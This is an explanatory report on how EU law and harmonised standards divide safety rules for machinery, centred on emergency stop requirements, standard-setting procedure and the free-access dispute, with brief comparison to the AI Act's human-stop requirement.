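# From legal duty to stop button: EU harmonised standards for machinery and for AI

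## How EU product law divides a safety rule between a law and a standard

A metalworking lathe spins a piece of steel against a cutting tool. Lathes sold in the European Union normally have a red, palm-sized emergency stop button. The button stems from both a law, which binds every manufacturer who sells in the EU, and a technical standard, which is a voluntary specification that engineers, manufacturers and other interested parties agree on in a standards body. The EU has used this method, known as the New Approach, to regulate many products since 1985, including toys and lifts.

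The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the newest EU machinery law, requires most machines to have an emergency stop device with a control that people can identify, see and reach quickly. It also forbids designs in which releasing the control restarts the machine. It does not specify the control's colour or shape. EN ISO 13850, the European standard on emergency stops, specifies red and lists the forms the control may take, including push-buttons and pull-cords. A lathe with no emergency stop will therefore normally break the law, while one with a blue button departs only from the standard, although its manufacturer must then find another way to show that operators will recognise the button in an emergency.

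### Before 1985: the detail in the law

The division arose more from a trade problem than a safety problem. National rules on machines differed, and a rule could keep foreign products out without protecting people any better. Lawmakers were still dealing with this problem for building-site hoists in 2006. In the preamble to that year's machinery directive, reprinted in the European Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2024), they noted that national requirements for hoists obstructed trade even though they did "not necessarily lead to different levels of health and safety".

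The usual remedy was harmonisation, which replaced the national rules with one European rule. Until the mid-1980s the European Community, the EU's predecessor, put all the technical and administrative requirements for a product into a directive, a European law that member states must turn into national law. *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (European Commission, 2022) traces this practice to national authorities, which traditionally wrote very detailed technical rules, usually because they lacked confidence in manufacturers on health and safety. In some fields, such as measuring instruments, public authorities even issued the certificates of conformity themselves.

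Lawmaking was slow because every government had to agree to every detail. The Council of Ministers, where national governments vote, needed unanimity in this field until 1986, so any one of ten member states could hold up a directive over a dimension or test method it disliked. In March 1985 Paul Channon, a British trade minister, called progress "disappointingly slow" in an answer recorded in Hansard (1985), the record of the UK Parliament. That December, Margaret Thatcher described common technical standards as "frequently held up by objections from one or two member states" (Hansard, 1985). Britain was pressing for reform, so neither was neutral, but the Commission's account of the period agrees with theirs.

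Governments first tried to prevent new trade barriers. Under a directive of March 1983, a member state that drafted a new technical rule had to notify the others and wait three months before adopting it, or six if anyone objected. The directive did not remove existing barriers.

The better idea came from the Court of Justice's 1979 ruling on Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur too weak to meet a German minimum for alcohol. The judges held that a product lawfully on sale in one member state should in principle be free to circulate in the rest. A country could refuse it only to protect a legitimate public interest, and only by proportionate means. The European Commission's Blue Guide concludes that European law does not need to contain non-essential requirements, because failing to meet them can never justify keeping a product out. On that reasoning, an inspector might turn back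 an imported lathe because it catches sleeves, but not because its bolts have an unfamiliar thread.

The judgment required authorities to accept machines they had never examined, but gave them no way to know that those machines were safe.

### The Resolution of 7 May 1985

The Council (1985) turned this reasoning into a legislative method in its *Resolution on a new approach to technical harmonization and standards*. It adopted four principles:

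- European legislation confines itself to the essential safety requirements (or other requirements in the general interest) that products must meet in order to move freely.
- Standards organisations draw up the technical specifications that manufacturers need, taking account of the current stage of technology.
- Those specifications stay voluntary.
- National authorities must presume that a product made to a harmonised standard meets the essential requirements. A producer may go another way, but then has to prove that the product meets them.

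Without the presumption of conformity, a manufacturer would gain no legal benefit from following a voluntary standard, and an inspector would have to judge every lathe directly against the law's general requirements.

The Council also wanted safeguards, since it was handing much of the content of safety rules to private bodies. The Commission would order standards through formal mandates, now called standardisation requests. A government that thought a standard inadequate could take its objection to a committee of national officials. Any member state could still pull a dangerous product off the market, even if it was certified.

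The Council wanted essential requirements "worded precisely enough" to create obligations that authorities can enforce and that a certification body can apply straight away where no standard exists. Machinery law, for example, requires a stop control to be clearly visible. A button inside a closed cabinet fails on the wording alone. A grey button on a grey panel probably fails too, although a manufacturer could argue the point. The wording gives little help in judging a blue button on a white panel, so that judgement depends mostly on the standard. Machinery law therefore seems to meet the Council's test for gross failures and to rely on standards for finer cases, which is roughly what the Council intended. If the standards are missing, a product law is still enforceable, but mainly against gross failures.

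The method does not suit every product. According to the European Commission's Blue Guide, it is appropriate only where lawmakers can distinguish essential requirements from technical specifications, the products are similar enough to share requirements, and the hazards are suitable for standardisation. Legislation on food and cars has often kept the older, detailed style. Machines meet these conditions fairly easily. A lathe and a packaging line are very different products, but both can crush a hand or drag in a sleeve, and being able to stop the movement at once usually helps on both.

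After the Council meeting, Channon told Parliament that the new arrangements would "simplify and speed up" the setting of product standards (Hansard 1985, 22 May). It is hard to establish whether they did. By the Commission's count, the New Approach produced some 27 directives, compared with some 700 traditional ones for industrial products, and those 27 opened whole industrial sectors to free movement. This is good evidence that each law became much wider, but weak evidence about speed, because majority voting replaced unanimity at almost the same time and either change could have broken the deadlock.

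Some of the delay also moved from the Council to the standards bodies. A European standard now takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). In October 2026 the Commission proposed rules to cut that to four. Adach (2026) explains in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for the group OpenForum Europe, that the proposal would replace the 2012 regulation that governs European standardisation today.

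### The basic terms, applied to the lathe

An *essential requirement* is a binding safety goal in an EU product law. Machinery law calls these goals "essential health and safety requirements", and the duty to give the lathe an emergency stop is one of them. A requirement applies only if the machine presents the hazard it addresses. If a manufacturer cannot fully meet the goal given the state of the art, the design must come as close to it as possible.

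A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that a recognised standards body adopts, at the Commission's request, to support an EU law. EN ISO 13850 is the harmonised standard for the lathe's red button. CEN and CENELEC develop the harmonised standards for machinery, and CENELEC handles electrical matters.

*Citation* means the publication of a standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, and it gives the standard its legal effect. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1586* (2023) lists the references for machinery. Each entry gives only the standard's number and title, such as "EN 1837:2020 Safety of machinery - Integral lighting of machines". That standard bears on the requirement that a machine's lighting must not cause dangerous stroboscopic effects. This matters a good deal on a lathe, because a spinning workpiece can look stationary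 under a flickering lamp.

*Presumption of conformity* is the legal assumption that a product built to a cited standard meets the requirements that standard covers. If the lathe's stop follows EN ISO 13850, an inspector starts by assuming that the stop is lawful. The assumption does not extend to the lamp or the guards, so the manufacturer must follow other standards for those parts or prove in another way that they comply.

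The *CE marking* is the pair of letters the manufacturer puts on the lathe to indicate that it conforms to every EU law that requires the marking. The letters must be visible, legible and indelible, and must be on the lathe before it goes on sale.

The manufacturer of an ordinary lathe can apply the CE marking without certification from an independent tester. It assesses the machine, draws up a declaration of conformity, takes responsibility for the machine's compliance and adds the letters. Only certain categories of machine, listed in law as posing a more serious risk, may need an outside examiner, known as a notified body. When a notified body has taken part, its identification number generally follows the letters. The preamble to the 2006 directive described the CE marking as the only marking that "guarantees" conformity. The 2023 regulation more accurately defines it as a marking by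 which the manufacturer "indicates" conformity.

These checking procedures addressed the problem of trust that the Cassis judgment had left open. As soon as governments began negotiating the first New Approach laws, they found that essential requirements and standards were not enough to make them rely on one another's products. In 1989 and 1990 the Council therefore adopted a common set of procedures from which lawmakers could choose. They range in strictness from the manufacturer controlling its own production to a notified body examining the design and the whole quality system.

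### The machinery laws from 1989 to 2027

The first law of this kind for machinery was Directive 89/392/EEC, adopted in 1989. A 1991 amendment extended it to mobile machinery and machinery for lifting goods, and a 1993 amendment extended it to safety components and machinery for lifting people. A second 1993 amendment introduced common rules on the CE marking.

Directive 98/37/EC combined the original directive and its amendments into a single text in 1998. Its successor, Directive 2006/42/EC, has applied since 29 December 2009. In its guide, the European Commission presents the 2006 directive as a clarification and consolidation without radical changes.

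Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 repeals the 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The directive governs new machines until that date, and dealers may continue afterwards to sell machines that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market before it. Because the new law is a regulation, it binds manufacturers directly, without the need for national legislation. It covers nearly anything with a drive and at least one moving part, apart from a list of exclusions such as cars, aircraft and most household appliances. It also covers some technology that hardly existed in machines in 1989. For example, a safety component whose behaviour evolves through machine learning must go through a procedure that involves a notified body.

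According to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary from EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, the regulation follows the directive in putting mandatory requirements in the law and most of the technical detail in harmonised standards.

The AI Act of 2024 uses the same method. It sets binding requirements for high-risk AI systems and relies on harmonised standards for the technical detail. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use as high-risk or if it serves as a safety component of certain regulated products. One of the requirements is that a person must be able to stop the system.

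## What machinery law itself says about stopping

*Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), which still governs new machines, sets out its rules on stopping in less than a page. Section 1.2.4 of Annex I, the directive's list of essential requirements, covers the normal stop, the operational stop, the emergency stop and the stopping of machines that work together. The emergency stop has the longest entry, at about 200 words. The European Commission's guide to the directive, written for manufacturers and inspectors, explains all four but is not legally binding.

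### The four rules

Every machine needs a *normal stop*, a control that brings it safely to a complete halt. On a lathe, this is the button the operator presses at the end of a job. Each workstation must also have a control that stops some or all of the machine, depending on what could hurt someone there. Stop controls have priority over start controls, so pressing stop works even if another operator is pressing start or a start button has jammed on. Once the dangerous parts have stopped, the machine must cut the energy supply to its actuators (the motors and cylinders that move those parts), because a fault in the controls could otherwise restart the machine.

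An *operational stop* leaves the power on. An operator who pauses a lathe to measure the workpiece, for example, may want the motor to stay powered so that work can resume quickly. The directive allows an operational stop in addition to the normal stop, but the control system must then monitor and maintain the standstill. The Commission classes this monitoring as a safety-related part of the control system, so it must be adequately reliable.

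An *emergency stop* is for a person who sees danger coming, or is already in it, despite the guards and other protective measures. It may stop the motor in the same way as the normal stop. It differs mainly in how easily people can find and reach it, and in what happens after they release it.

Under the rule on *machines that work together*, all these controls may also have to stop connected equipment. For example, when a conveyor feeds a packaging machine and would be dangerous if it kept running, the packaging machine's stop controls must be able to stop the conveyor too. A manufacturer may divide a long line into zones with separate stops. The Commission says the manufacturer must then make clear which machines belong to which zone, and that a running zone must not endanger people in a stopped one.

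### The emergency stop, clause by clause

Manufacturers must fit at least one emergency stop device so that people can avert a present or imminent danger. The Commission uses "device" to mean both the button and whatever brings the machine to rest, so a well-placed button with an inadequate brake does not comply.

Hand-held or hand-guided portable machines, such as drills, are exempt. The directive gives no reason, but the operator's hands are already at the controls. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) keeps the exemption. It also requires that the operator of such a tool normally be able to start and stop it without letting go of the handles, and that the tool not keep running once they let go.

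Machines are also exempt if an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not enable the special measures needed to deal with the danger.

On all other machines the control must be clearly identifiable, clearly visible and quickly accessible, because a split-second reaction may be crucial. The Commission notes that these controls are usually red on a yellow background, a colour scheme from EN ISO 13850.

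The need for quick access affects the type of control as well as its position. Someone with both hands caught can't press a palm button, so the Commission suggests a pedal, or a bar that another part of the body can press. Along a conveyor, the control can be a wire or rope. The number of controls depends on the size of the machine and on where people work, including maintenance staff. The directive generally prohibits controls inside a danger zone, but some machines need an emergency stop there so that a person the operator cannot see can prevent the machine from starting.

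Easy access conflicts with another requirement, that controls involving a hazard respond only to deliberate action. The Commission suggests a collar around the button as one way to prevent accidental operation, and on building machinery a collar also keeps debris off. But it can also stop a hand from reaching the button. *Emergency Stop Devices* (2014), a paper from the Machinery Working Group, the expert group that approves the Commission's guidance, concluded that a full collar on an emergency stop is in principle unacceptable, although a manufacturer could show by testing that a particular one was suitable.

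The emergency stop device must stop the hazardous process "as quickly as possible ...". For example, some lathes grip the workpiece with hydraulic pressure, and an emergency stop that released the pressure too early could throw the workpiece across the workshop. Sometimes an immediate power cut is enough. If the machine needs a controlled stop, the motor may have to stay powered until the parts are still, and a raised part may need power after that to keep it from falling. The Commission accepts all three approaches.

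Besides stopping the machine, the device must, where necessary, trigger or permit "safeguard movements", such as opening a pair of rollers that has trapped a hand. Other functions may have to keep running for safety, and the Commission gives cooling and dust extraction as examples.

After someone presses and releases the button, the device must hold the stop command until a person deliberately resets it. Engineers call this latching. A button that springs back and ends the stop command fails the requirement, as does one that locks down without stopping the machine. The second failure may be worse, because a maintenance worker could see the pressed button and assume the machine was safe.

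Resetting the emergency stop button may permit a restart but must not cause one. To restart the machine, someone must then use the normal start control. The general rule on starting lets some machines restart automatically, or when a guard closes, if that creates no hazard, but the emergency stop clause contains no such exception.

The emergency stop must also work at all times, in every operating mode. If a machine has a setting mode in which it runs slowly with a guard open, for example, the button must still work in that mode. The Machinery Working Group applied this clause to the "flap stop", a device found on small machines such as bench drills. Pressing the red mushroom-shaped button on its yellow flap pushes the flap against an ordinary stop switch underneath. The group concluded that the device cannot serve as an emergency stop because the flap can stay open, with the red button swung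 out of the way.

Finally, an emergency stop backs up other safeguards but does not replace them. It does nothing until somebody notices the danger and acts, so a lathe manufacturer cannot leave off a guard because the machine has an emergency stop. Light curtains and pressure mats stop a machine when they detect a person, but the Working Group classes them as protective devices, and a machine that has them still needs an emergency stop.

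### A machine that cannot stop any faster

The exemption for machines that an emergency stop would not make safer is the hardest part of the text to apply. For example, an industrial centrifuge with a heavy rotor might take 90 seconds to stop, even if its normal stop already brakes as hard as is safe. An emergency stop using the same brake would take just as long. Harder braking might tip the machine over or break up the rotor, and the Commission says both risks can rule out a quicker stop. The centrifuge would therefore be exempt.

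Now suppose the normal stop only cuts the power, and the rotor coasts for five minutes. The Commission's test is whether a significantly quicker stop is *possible* without creating further risks. If a brake could safely stop the rotor in 90 seconds, the exemption does not apply, even if the manufacturer points out that an emergency stop button that only cut the power would be no faster. The manufacturer has to compare its normal stop with the best emergency stop it could fit, so it cannot escape the duty through poor design.

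The wording is less clear about a machine on which an emergency stop would be no faster than the normal stop but would reduce the risk in another way. For example, two rollers might halt at once under either control, but the emergency stop could also move them apart to free a hand. The better reading is probably that these rollers need an emergency stop, because both grounds for the exemption explain why the device "would not lessen the risk", and here it clearly would. Read literally, though, the "either ... or" in the exemption means that an equal stopping time is enough to exempt them. The Commission does not discuss such a case, but it also asks whether the device would reduce the risk compared with the normal stop.

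Distance raises a similar problem. On a large machine, someone could press a button near the danger sooner, even if it might stop the movement no faster once pressed. The Commission addresses this by requiring that, if a machine has no emergency stop, its normal stop must be clearly identifiable, clearly visible and quickly accessible, even to people who do not know the machine. The manufacturer of the exempt centrifuge therefore mainly avoids fitting a second control and the latching mechanism.

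### What the text settles and what it leaves open

The directive is most specific about how the emergency stop behaves. An inspector can test much of this without consulting a standard, and most of the checks have a yes-or-no result. The inspector presses the button, lets go and sees whether the machine stays stopped, then resets the button and sees whether anything moves. Repeating the test in each operating mode shows whether the emergency stop is available in all of them.

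Most of the open choices are about appearance or amount:

| Design choice | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Clearly identifiable and visible | Which colour |
| Height | Quick access, with allowance for operators of different sizes | Any measurement |
| Force | Resistance that suits the action, and a control strong enough for foreseeable forces | How hard a person should have to push |
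| Braking | A stop as quick as possible, without additional risks | The stopping time, and when to cut the power |
| Reliability | No hazardous situation from a fault in the control system | An acceptable failure rate |

EN ISO 13850 and the standards it works with answer some of these questions. A single legal braking time would make little sense, because a time that suits a bench drill could wreck a centrifuge. A more serious gap is that the directive gives no figure for how unlikely a control system failure must be, even though any control system can fail eventually.

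The requirement is broad, since the same 200 words cover a drill and a long conveyor, but it is fairly specific about what the device must do. Its wording on availability was enough to exclude the flap stop, even though that device had a red button on a yellow background and did stop the drill. The wording was less decisive on protective collars. The Working Group could reject full collars in principle because a stop device must be "quickly accessible", but it needed a test method to say which partial collars were acceptable, and in 2014 that method was still only in a proposed amendment to EN ISO 13850. Latching, restart and availability are therefore useful points on which to compare the requirement with Article 14 of the AI Act, under which a person must be able to stop a high-risk AI system.

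### Changes since 1989

Most of this text goes back to the first machinery directive. *Essential health and safety requirements* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1989), Annex I to that directive, already contained the duty to fit an emergency stop, the same two exemptions and the rule that releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine. It had no rule on operational stops, did not describe the emergency stop as a back-up and did not expressly require it to work at all times, although it did provide that no control mode could override the emergency stop.

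The 1989 latching rule prohibited a control that stopped the machine before locking into position. The 2006 rule prohibits a control that locks without giving a stop command, and separately requires the latch to hold the command after the person lets go, so it covers both faults. The rule for linked machines also became wider. In 1989 it applied to equipment "upstream and/or downstream", which might not include a robot working beside the line. Since 2006 it has applied to "all related equipment".

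The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 20 June 1991 amending Directive 89/392/EEC* (1991) excluded the travelling function of mobile machinery from the stopping rules. Self-propelled machines instead needed something much closer to a car's brakes than to a stop button, with a main device for slowing and stopping and, where safety required it, an independent emergency device in case the main one failed.

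The European Commission wrote in its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which led to the 2006 directive, that the essential requirements had "not been fundamentally changed". This is fair for emergency stops, although the directive did make some substantive additions to the rules on latching and availability.

The 2023 regulation barely changes the four stopping rules. It replaces "must" with "shall" and adds "or related product" after "machinery", so the Commission's existing explanations remain useful. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a news page from a seller of CE-marking software, the Commission had published only four chapters of a new guide by 11 November 2026, none about stopping.

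The changes that affect stopping are in other parts of the regulation. Users must, where applicable, be able to test a machine's safety functions, which should include its emergency stop. Losing a network connection must not prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. Mobile machines that work without a driver must, where relevant, let a remote supervisor stop them, start them or move them to a safe position. The supervisor may do so only when they can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are operational.

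The rule on losing a wireless control signal has become less specific. In 2006 the European Parliament and Council required machines under wireless control to stop automatically when they no longer received correct signals. Their 2023 regulation requires only that a failed connection "shall not lead to a hazardous situation". This presumably allows for machines that would be dangerous to stop suddenly, but the manufacturer or a standards body now has to decide what the machine should do when the signal is lost.

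## Getting a machinery standard requested, written and cited

CEN and CENELEC can write a standard on almost any subject, but it counts as harmonised only if the Commission asked for it. Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the general EU law on standardisation, sets out the steps from that request to citation in the Official Journal. The Commission controls the request and the citation, and the standards bodies control most of the steps in between.

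### The request

Most of today's machinery standards go back to M/396, a letter of 19 December 2006. In it, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to check the standards they had written for the previous machinery directive, correct any that did not fit the 2006 directive, and give manufacturers specifications for meeting the new requirements. Nearly twenty years later, the letter was still the basis for dozens of new and revised standards in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026).

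The European Commission issued a new request for the 2023 regulation in January 2025. According to its *Commission Implementing Decision of 20.1.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), it first consulted the standards bodies, the stakeholder organisations that receive EU funding, and a committee of national officials for machinery. Another committee of officials, which deals with standardisation in general, also gave its opinion. CEN and CENELEC could have refused the request. Once they accept a request, they must draw up a work programme with a timetable and a responsible technical committee for each standard.

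The request also limits what the drafters may write. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) list five areas that need new standards, including machines that learn, and 75 areas with existing ones. The lathe falls under an entry for machine tools that shape cold metal. In all these areas, drafters may not change the regulation's definitions or make conformity depend on a company's management system or its staff's qualifications. The Commission also wants technical requirements to come with test methods or another check that different people can repeat. A standard that ignores these limits may not be cited, even if it passes every vote.

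### Drafting, enquiry and vote

CEN/TC 114, CEN's technical committee for machinery safety, and its international counterpart, ISO/TC 199, handle standards for emergency stops. ISO is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, and its Vienna Agreement with CEN allows one text to serve as both a European and an international standard. The two committees worked together on the current edition of EN ISO 13850, and CEN approved ISO's text unchanged, according to BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the version that the British standards body sells. National bodies take part through their own committees, such as BSI's committee on the safeguarding of machinery.

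CEN's rules encourage basing European standards on international ones. IBF Solutions' *Current developments regarding ISO and IEC standards in the EU Official Journal* explains that a European standard with no international standard behind it needs the unanimous approval of the national bodies. Joint standards also let manufacturers sell the same stop button in Europe and elsewhere. But many of the countries voting at ISO have no reason to care whether the text fits EU law. In its 2025 request, the European Commission therefore told CEN and CENELEC to guide any joint work themselves and to explain how they would keep the result in line with EU law.

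When a committee has a full draft, it opens a *public enquiry*, in which the national bodies collect comments and vote. The revision of EN ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment for machines, has stalled at this stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* reports a negative vote on the second draft. One unresolved dispute concerns the term "tolerable risk", which is common internationally but does not appear in the 2023 regulation. The regulation refers to "residual risk", the risk that remains after the manufacturer has taken protective measures. The European Trade Union Confederation wants the standard to follow the regulation. The drafters have agreed to try a third draft.

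France separately objected to the same draft, telling the Commission's expert group in April 2026 that the regulation requires physical guards where the draft would allow alternatives if guards were impractical. The group broadly agreed that the draft needed work, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

The Commission also has outside specialists, known as HAS consultants, who compare standards with the law. CEN can still publish a standard that gets a poor assessment, but the standard may be kept out of the Official Journal. IBF Solutions estimates that the assessment takes about seven months. An expert on the ISO robotics committee told the company that getting a positive assessment for the new robot safety standards had taken "a great deal of effort". In April 2026 some members of the expert group suggested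 that the Commission should take the more restrictive view and move on whenever the consultants and the standards bodies disagreed.

A final vote follows. ISO publishes an international standard only if at least 75% of the member bodies that vote approve it, and CEN's own members must also approve it. CEN approved the current emergency stop standard on 5 September 2015. Its 33 national members then had until May 2016 to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

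### Annex ZA and citation

A harmonised standard has an annex, usually called Annex ZA, that links its contents to the law. The annex in EN ISO 13850:2015 lists only requirement 1.2.4.3, the directive's section on emergency stops. The annexes in the previous edition, BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2008), claimed to cover all of section 1.2.4, including its rules on other kinds of stop. The later claim is more accurate, since the standard deals only with emergency stops. A lathe manufacturer who follows it therefore gains no presumption of conformity for the ordinary stop button.

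CEN and CENELEC introduced a more demanding template for these annexes in September 2026. Drafters must now go through all the essential requirements, and under the 2025 request they must also identify any relevant ones that the standard does not cover. This should make it harder to overstate what a standard covers.

The Commission, together with CEN and CENELEC, checks whether the standard complies with the request. The Commission then makes the final decision to cite the standard in full, cite it with a restriction or not cite it. The presumption of conformity begins on the day the reference appears in the Official Journal. When a new edition replaces an old one, the Commission usually keeps the old reference valid for a while so that manufacturers can adapt their designs.

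### General standards and standards for one machine

Machinery standards have three types, which differ in how many machines they cover and in how much legal protection they give.

A *type-A* standard sets out basic concepts and design principles for all machinery. The European Commission listed only two in 2023, one of which was EN ISO 12100. Following a type-A standard is not enough on its own to show that a machine meets the law.

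A *type-B* standard deals with one aspect of safety, such as noise, or one kind of safeguard, such as a two-hand control, on a wide range of machines. EN ISO 13850 is a type-B standard. It gives a presumption only if a type-C standard or the manufacturer's own risk assessment shows that the solution is adequate for the machine. A lathe manufacturer that fits a compliant red button must therefore also establish that this kind of stop suits a lathe.

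A *type-C* standard gives detailed requirements for one kind of machine, such as a press brake or a snow thrower. In its 2025 request, the Commission asks the drafters to cover as many of that machine's essential requirements as they can. Type C is usually the most convenient type for a manufacturer, because much of the risk assessment is already done.

If a type-C standard differs from a type-A or type-B standard, the type-C standard takes precedence. EN ISO 13850 had to cover conveyors, lathes and packaging lines, while a type-C committee knows where people stand at its machine and what can go wrong there. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), the second edition of ISO 13850, limited this precedence to machines built according to the type-C standard, presumably to stop manufacturers from applying one convenient clause and ignoring the rest.

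Industrial robots show how a type-C standard settles the number and position of emergency stops. The directive requires "one or more" emergency stop devices and quick access to them. The 2011 edition of EN ISO 10218-1, the type-C standard for robots, required an emergency stop at every control station from which someone could start the robot moving or create another hazard. A robot with a fixed control panel and a handheld programming unit therefore needed at least two, one on the panel and one on the unit, which an inspector could check by counting.

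### Restrictions and formal objections

A type-C committee can also relax a general rule too far. EN ISO 11850, a standard for forestry machinery, allowed the first step to be 700 mm above the ground instead of 550 mm on wheeled feller-bunchers, which cut and gather trees, and wheeled skidders, which drag felled trees. After discussing the standard with national officials and stakeholders, the European Commission concluded in 2023 that the higher step did not allow for differences in operators' body size and could make people slip or fall. It cited the standard with a restriction, so manufacturers could still benefit from the rest of it.

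The 2023 list had only five such restrictions among several hundred references. A standards body can remove the problem by revising the standard. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1813* (2021), the Commission restricted EN 474-1, the standard for earth-moving machinery, in 2015. By 2023 it had accepted a new edition.

A member state or the European Parliament can also make a *formal objection* to a harmonised standard, even long after its citation, if it thinks the standard does not fully meet the requirements it is supposed to cover. The Commission consults national officials and decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

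At the April 2026 meeting, France objected to EN ISO 5395-3, the 2013 standard for ride-on lawnmowers, because the mowers can overturn. It had accident data to support its case, and other governments supported stricter rules on stability. The Commission put the matter on the next meeting's agenda. Objections are a useful safeguard because some faults become obvious only after years of use, but people had been using the mowers throughout the 13 years between the standard and this objection.

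### Four editions of the emergency stop standard

CEN has published four editions of its emergency stop standard since 1992:

| European edition | Source of the text | Machinery directives supported | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 418:1992 | CEN | 1989 and 1998 | November 2006 |
| EN ISO 13850:2006 | ISO's second edition | 1998 | May 2008 |
| EN ISO 13850:2008 | ISO's second edition, unchanged | 1998 and 2006 | November 2015 |
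| EN ISO 13850:2015 | ISO's third edition | 2006 | Still current |

CEN's *EN 418:1992* (1992) was a purely European standard. ISO published the first edition of its own standard in 1996, so two standards covered the same subject for ten years. In November 2006, CEN's *Safety of machinery* (2006) adopted ISO's second edition and replaced EN 418.

ISO described two changes in that second edition as significant. A person now had to reset the emergency stop command by hand, and the device had to latch mechanically. ISO was comparing the text with its own 1996 edition, not with EN 418. The 1989 directive already assumed a control that locked in position, so the changes probably made less difference in Europe than elsewhere.

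The 2008 edition has the same technical text as the 2006 one. CEN reissued the standard with a second annex because a new machinery directive was about to apply and the existing annex referred only to the old one. CEN's *Safety of machinery* (2008) therefore lists two Commission requests, M/396 and the earlier M/079.

ISO revised the technical content again in 2015. The new edition defines protective collars, which it calls shrouds, and has a clause on preventing unintended operation.

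According to ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the standard entered a periodic review on 15 October 2025. In such a review, ISO's members say whether to confirm, revise or withdraw a standard. The 2015 edition remains current.

### The dispute over free access

A manufacturer normally has to buy EN ISO 13850 to read it. According to *Is It Really All about the Money*, a journal article on European standardisation, the standards bodies hold the copyright and so control who can read and distribute the text.

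Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts laws and standards online, and Right to Know, an Irish transparency group, challenged this arrangement. They asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety, and it refused in January 2019. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021, but the Court of Justice overturned it on 5 March 2024. IBF Solutions' *ECJ ruling* explains that the Commission gives a harmonised standard legal effect by citing it, which makes the standard part of EU law, and that people must be able to read the law to check whether a product complies with it. The Court therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

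In *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies' funding*, Fortuna (2024) reported that the ruling could slow what he called the standards bodies' lucrative business. The applicants' lawyers thought the ruling opened every cited standard to the public, but the standards bodies stressed that the judges had not abolished their copyright. In September 2024, national bodies began to set up websites where people could read certain standards but not download them.

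*Uncertainty in standardisation*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), reports that the Commission read the judgment broadly, as requiring free access to all harmonised standards, including those based on international ones, with no compensation for the bodies that wrote them. ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, sued the Commission on 6 December 2024. They argued that it had disclosed their standards without establishing an overriding public interest in those particular texts, had infringed their copyright and had failed to consult them. *Case T-631/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) also records a complaint that the Commission had not considered the effect on international relations.

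The lawsuit soon affected machine builders, because CEN and CENELEC stopped proposing new EN ISO and EN IEC standards for citation while the copyright question was open. The two organisations say such standards make up 49% of the harmonised standards for machinery. IBF Solutions, which may have counted differently, puts the share at just under a quarter, but even that would be about 200 standards.

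Existing citations remained valid, so EN ISO 13850:2015 was unaffected, but new editions had to wait to be cited. EN ISO 13855, for example, specifies how far a safeguard must be from the danger. One such safeguard is the two-hand control, which makes the operator keep both hands on buttons while the machine moves. According to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for safeguards*, the new edition increased one of the distances used to position an uncovered two-hand control from 250 mm to 550 mm. CEN sent the new edition to its members at the end of 2024, but the Commission did not cite it until September 2026. For nearly two years, therefore, a manufacturer could claim the presumption by using the old figure but not the safer new one.

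The Commission and ISO reached an agreement in October 2025, and on 20 October CEN and CENELEC began submitting EN ISO standards again. The batch of citations in March 2026 still contained no EN ISO standards, because the standards bodies had sent it to the Commission in August 2025. The backlog began to clear on 7 September 2026, when the Commission cited the new edition of EN ISO 13855, the 2025 robot standards and many others, including EN IEC standards.

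Who pays for free access to standards is still unsettled. On 21 April 2026 the Court of Justice decided a related case, C-155/24, which IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of 'Free access to harmonised standards'* compares with the 2024 judgment. *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* (Clarke-Williams, 2026) reports that people affected by an EU law must have access to the standards built into it, even if those standards are protected by intellectual property, and that the EU would be responsible for the cost. If the EU pays, drafting committees could survive the loss of sales.

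### Moving the standards to the 2023 regulation

The Commission has repealed the entire list of current citations for machinery with effect from 20 January 2027, the day the 2023 regulation starts to apply. If no new list replaces it, manufacturers will still be able to sell machines, but no machine will have a presumption of conformity under the new law.

In 2008 CEN reissued the emergency stop standard with a new annex to account for a change of directive. Doing that for hundreds of standards at once would take too long, so the Commission plans to cite most of the existing texts again as they are. CEN and CENELEC's committees have been carrying out a *gap analysis*, which compares each standard with the regulation's new or significantly different requirements. In April 2026 the Commission said that this work covered about 670 standards and was nearly finished. CEN and CENELEC had submitted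 665 analyses and expected to add another 60 to 80, followed by a smaller batch.

If a standard does not cover a new requirement, the Commission can still cite the standard with a restriction. IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation* describes an example that officials presented in October 2026. The standard for two-roll mills, which process rubber and plastic, might lose the presumption of conformity for three requirements: protection against corruption, the reliability of control systems, and moving parts. "Corruption" here means accidental or deliberate interference with the software, data or connections that keep a machine safe. Restrictions were rare under the directive but may therefore become common under the regulation, mostly because the law has changed rather than because anyone has found faults in the standards.

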